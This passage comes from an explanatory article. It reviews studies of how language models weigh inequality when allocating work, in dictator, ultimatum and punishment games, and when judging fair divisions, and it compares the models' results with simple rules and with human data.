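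| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

The other models were DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1, Hunyuan-TurboS, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat, o3, o4-mini, GLM-4.5, two versions of Qwen3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Most were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

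Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, favouring output over equality. The models created a lot of inequality, but a good utilitarian would have produced much more output in exchange. The rule that favours the highest returns earned 122, while no model reached 70. GPT-5-High produced both less equality and less output than DeepSeek-V3, so no trade-off between the two can justify its results.

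The paper's own analysis suggests that at least some of the inequality is better explained by models misjudging who was good at the work. Models that did well on a popular chatbot ranking tended to trust the recipients' initial ratings over their actual results, so they kept giving work to recipients with impressive profiles and mediocre returns. A stronger inequality penalty would not correct that mistake.

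The models also did poorly against simple rules. Giving each task to whoever had received the fewest beat every model, as did favouring the recipients with the highest returns. Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models. A fourth rule, which limited the work to the six recipients with the best returns so far, scored only 34.25, about the same as choosing at random. This is hard to explain when always favouring the best recipients did so well, so the exact scores may be weak evidence of how the models would allocate work to people.

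### What changes the allocations

When Shi and colleagues asked for shorter explanations, the models' allocations became less equal and more productive. The equality of DeepSeek-V3's allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in one sentence. A company that limits output to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets the work.

They also tried four additions to the instructions with the five best and five worst models. The table shows the average changes.

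| Addition | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for equal allocations | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| Penalties for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Evidence and social norms | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat of penalties. Its equality rose by 0.23 and its return fell by almost 18. Shi and colleagues treat these shifts as a sign that the models are easy to influence, which is a fair worry if recipients can insert such messages. But somebody who promises a reward for equal allocations has also told the model what they want, and a useful assistant should respond to that. The response to shorter explanations is a clearer problem, since a length limit has nothing to do with how to share out work.

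### Language models in dictator and ultimatum games

Economic games seem to offer a simpler way to measure a model's attitude to inequality. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four families of models with people. In the dictator game, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. In the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek accepted smaller offers than people did. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, this pattern looks like a high beta and a low alpha.

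In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) fitted both weights to Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played the ultimatum game with between 2 and 10 units to divide, 100 times for each amount.

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |
| Human values that Corazzini and colleagues cite | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis | 0.467 | 0.331 |

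Corazzini and colleagues say that people usually have a higher alpha than beta, while Gemma-7B has a higher beta than alpha. But most of the human estimates in the meta-analysis don't show a higher alpha either, and Gemma-7B's alpha is almost the same as the human average.

The fitted alpha also doesn't match the model's choices. Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma-7B accepted practically any positive offer. A responder with an alpha of 0.454 would reject any offer below 24 per cent of the money, including 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires an alpha of at most 0.125. The beta is also doubtful because it is estimated from offers, which may partly reflect the risk of rejection.

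*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several other studies in which models did reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers, though results varied by model and wording. In the dictator games of *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave away more of a pot of 5 to 15 dollars after the researchers induced sadness. People's giving shifts in the same direction, but a fairness weight that depends on the mood of the prompt isn't much use for predicting what a model will do at work.

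A person who gives away half of 10 dollars loses 5 dollars they could have spent, but a language model loses nothing unless its training or instructions make it value the payoff. Its training data also probably includes many descriptions of games in which players divide money, so it may be repeating how a decent person is supposed to play.

### Punishing unfairness and judging divisions

Models seem much less tolerant than people of unfairness between others. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models and people saw how one player had divided 30 units with another and could pay to punish. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high,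 and it depended less on the cost.

A penalty proportional to the gap can't explain that jump, because a gap of 2 is much closer to 0 than to 10. The models act more as if they were enforcing a rule that the shares must be equal. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar task, in which punishment took away everything the first player had kept and gave none of it to the second. Punishing a 16–14 split there leaves the players with 0 and 14, which destroys 16 units and widens the gap from 2 to 14. Several models still punished about as much as people did.

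The option to punish greatly increased people's contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but it can have the opposite effect on language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 per cent of each agent's budget. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in two models that never punished. A typical model punished in nearly every run.

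In fair-division tasks, models judge allocations. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, called envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers another's share, fair significantly more often than people did. They called most other kinds of division fair less often than people did, including proportional ones, in which everybody gets at least an equal share by their own valuation. These models therefore applied a stricter standard than people, who are more willing to accept divisions that aren't envy-free.

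### Whether games predict other decisions

Different studies found models that gave generously as dictators, punished a 16–14 split, or gave most of the work to a few recipients. Together, these results show no obvious single attitude to inequality, but the studies used different models and versions, so they can't show that any one model is inconsistent.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested the same models in several settings. They used three models from 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each answered 15 sets of questions of the kind that economists use to measure preferences, such as choices between ways of dividing money. Each also played three games that lasted up to five rounds:

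- In a public good game, contributions raised the players' total earnings but cost the contributor.
- In a collective-risk game, both players could lose much of their money if they contributed too little between them.
- In a shared-resource game, taking too much could destroy the resource.

The other player followed a fixed rule that the model knew. Abels and colleagues varied the starting money, the returns and the environmental effects across 500 situations per game, so that a model often couldn't earn more, help the other player and reduce the gap between them at the same time.

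They assumed that the models valued money for themselves and their partner, the environment, and the gap between the two players. A positive weight on the gap penalizes inequality, and a negative weight rewards it. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, theirs uses the same weight whichever player is ahead.

A model that contributes little may give no weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to plan beyond the current round. To allow for mistakes, the fitting procedure also estimated how far ahead the model planned, how closely its choices followed its preferences and whether it tended to repeat its last move.

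Preferences estimated from the questions did not consistently predict how the models played, a result similar to what Blanco and colleagues found in people. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others. A questionnaire about dividing money therefore seems a poor way to predict how a model will act when several goals conflict, and watching it in a related game works better.

Even the games differ from a job such as assigning shifts or hospital beds, because they had two players and the model was one of them, with its own payoff at stake. Anyone who wants to use a model as an allocator would learn more by testing it on realistic cases, with the length limits and instructions it will have in use.

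Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 written personas, some of which disliked inequality and some of which wanted it. The models' choices broadly reflected these instructions, but how closely depended on the model, the game and the kind of preference. So developers can give a model something like an inequality penalty in plain words, but they can't set its weight exactly.
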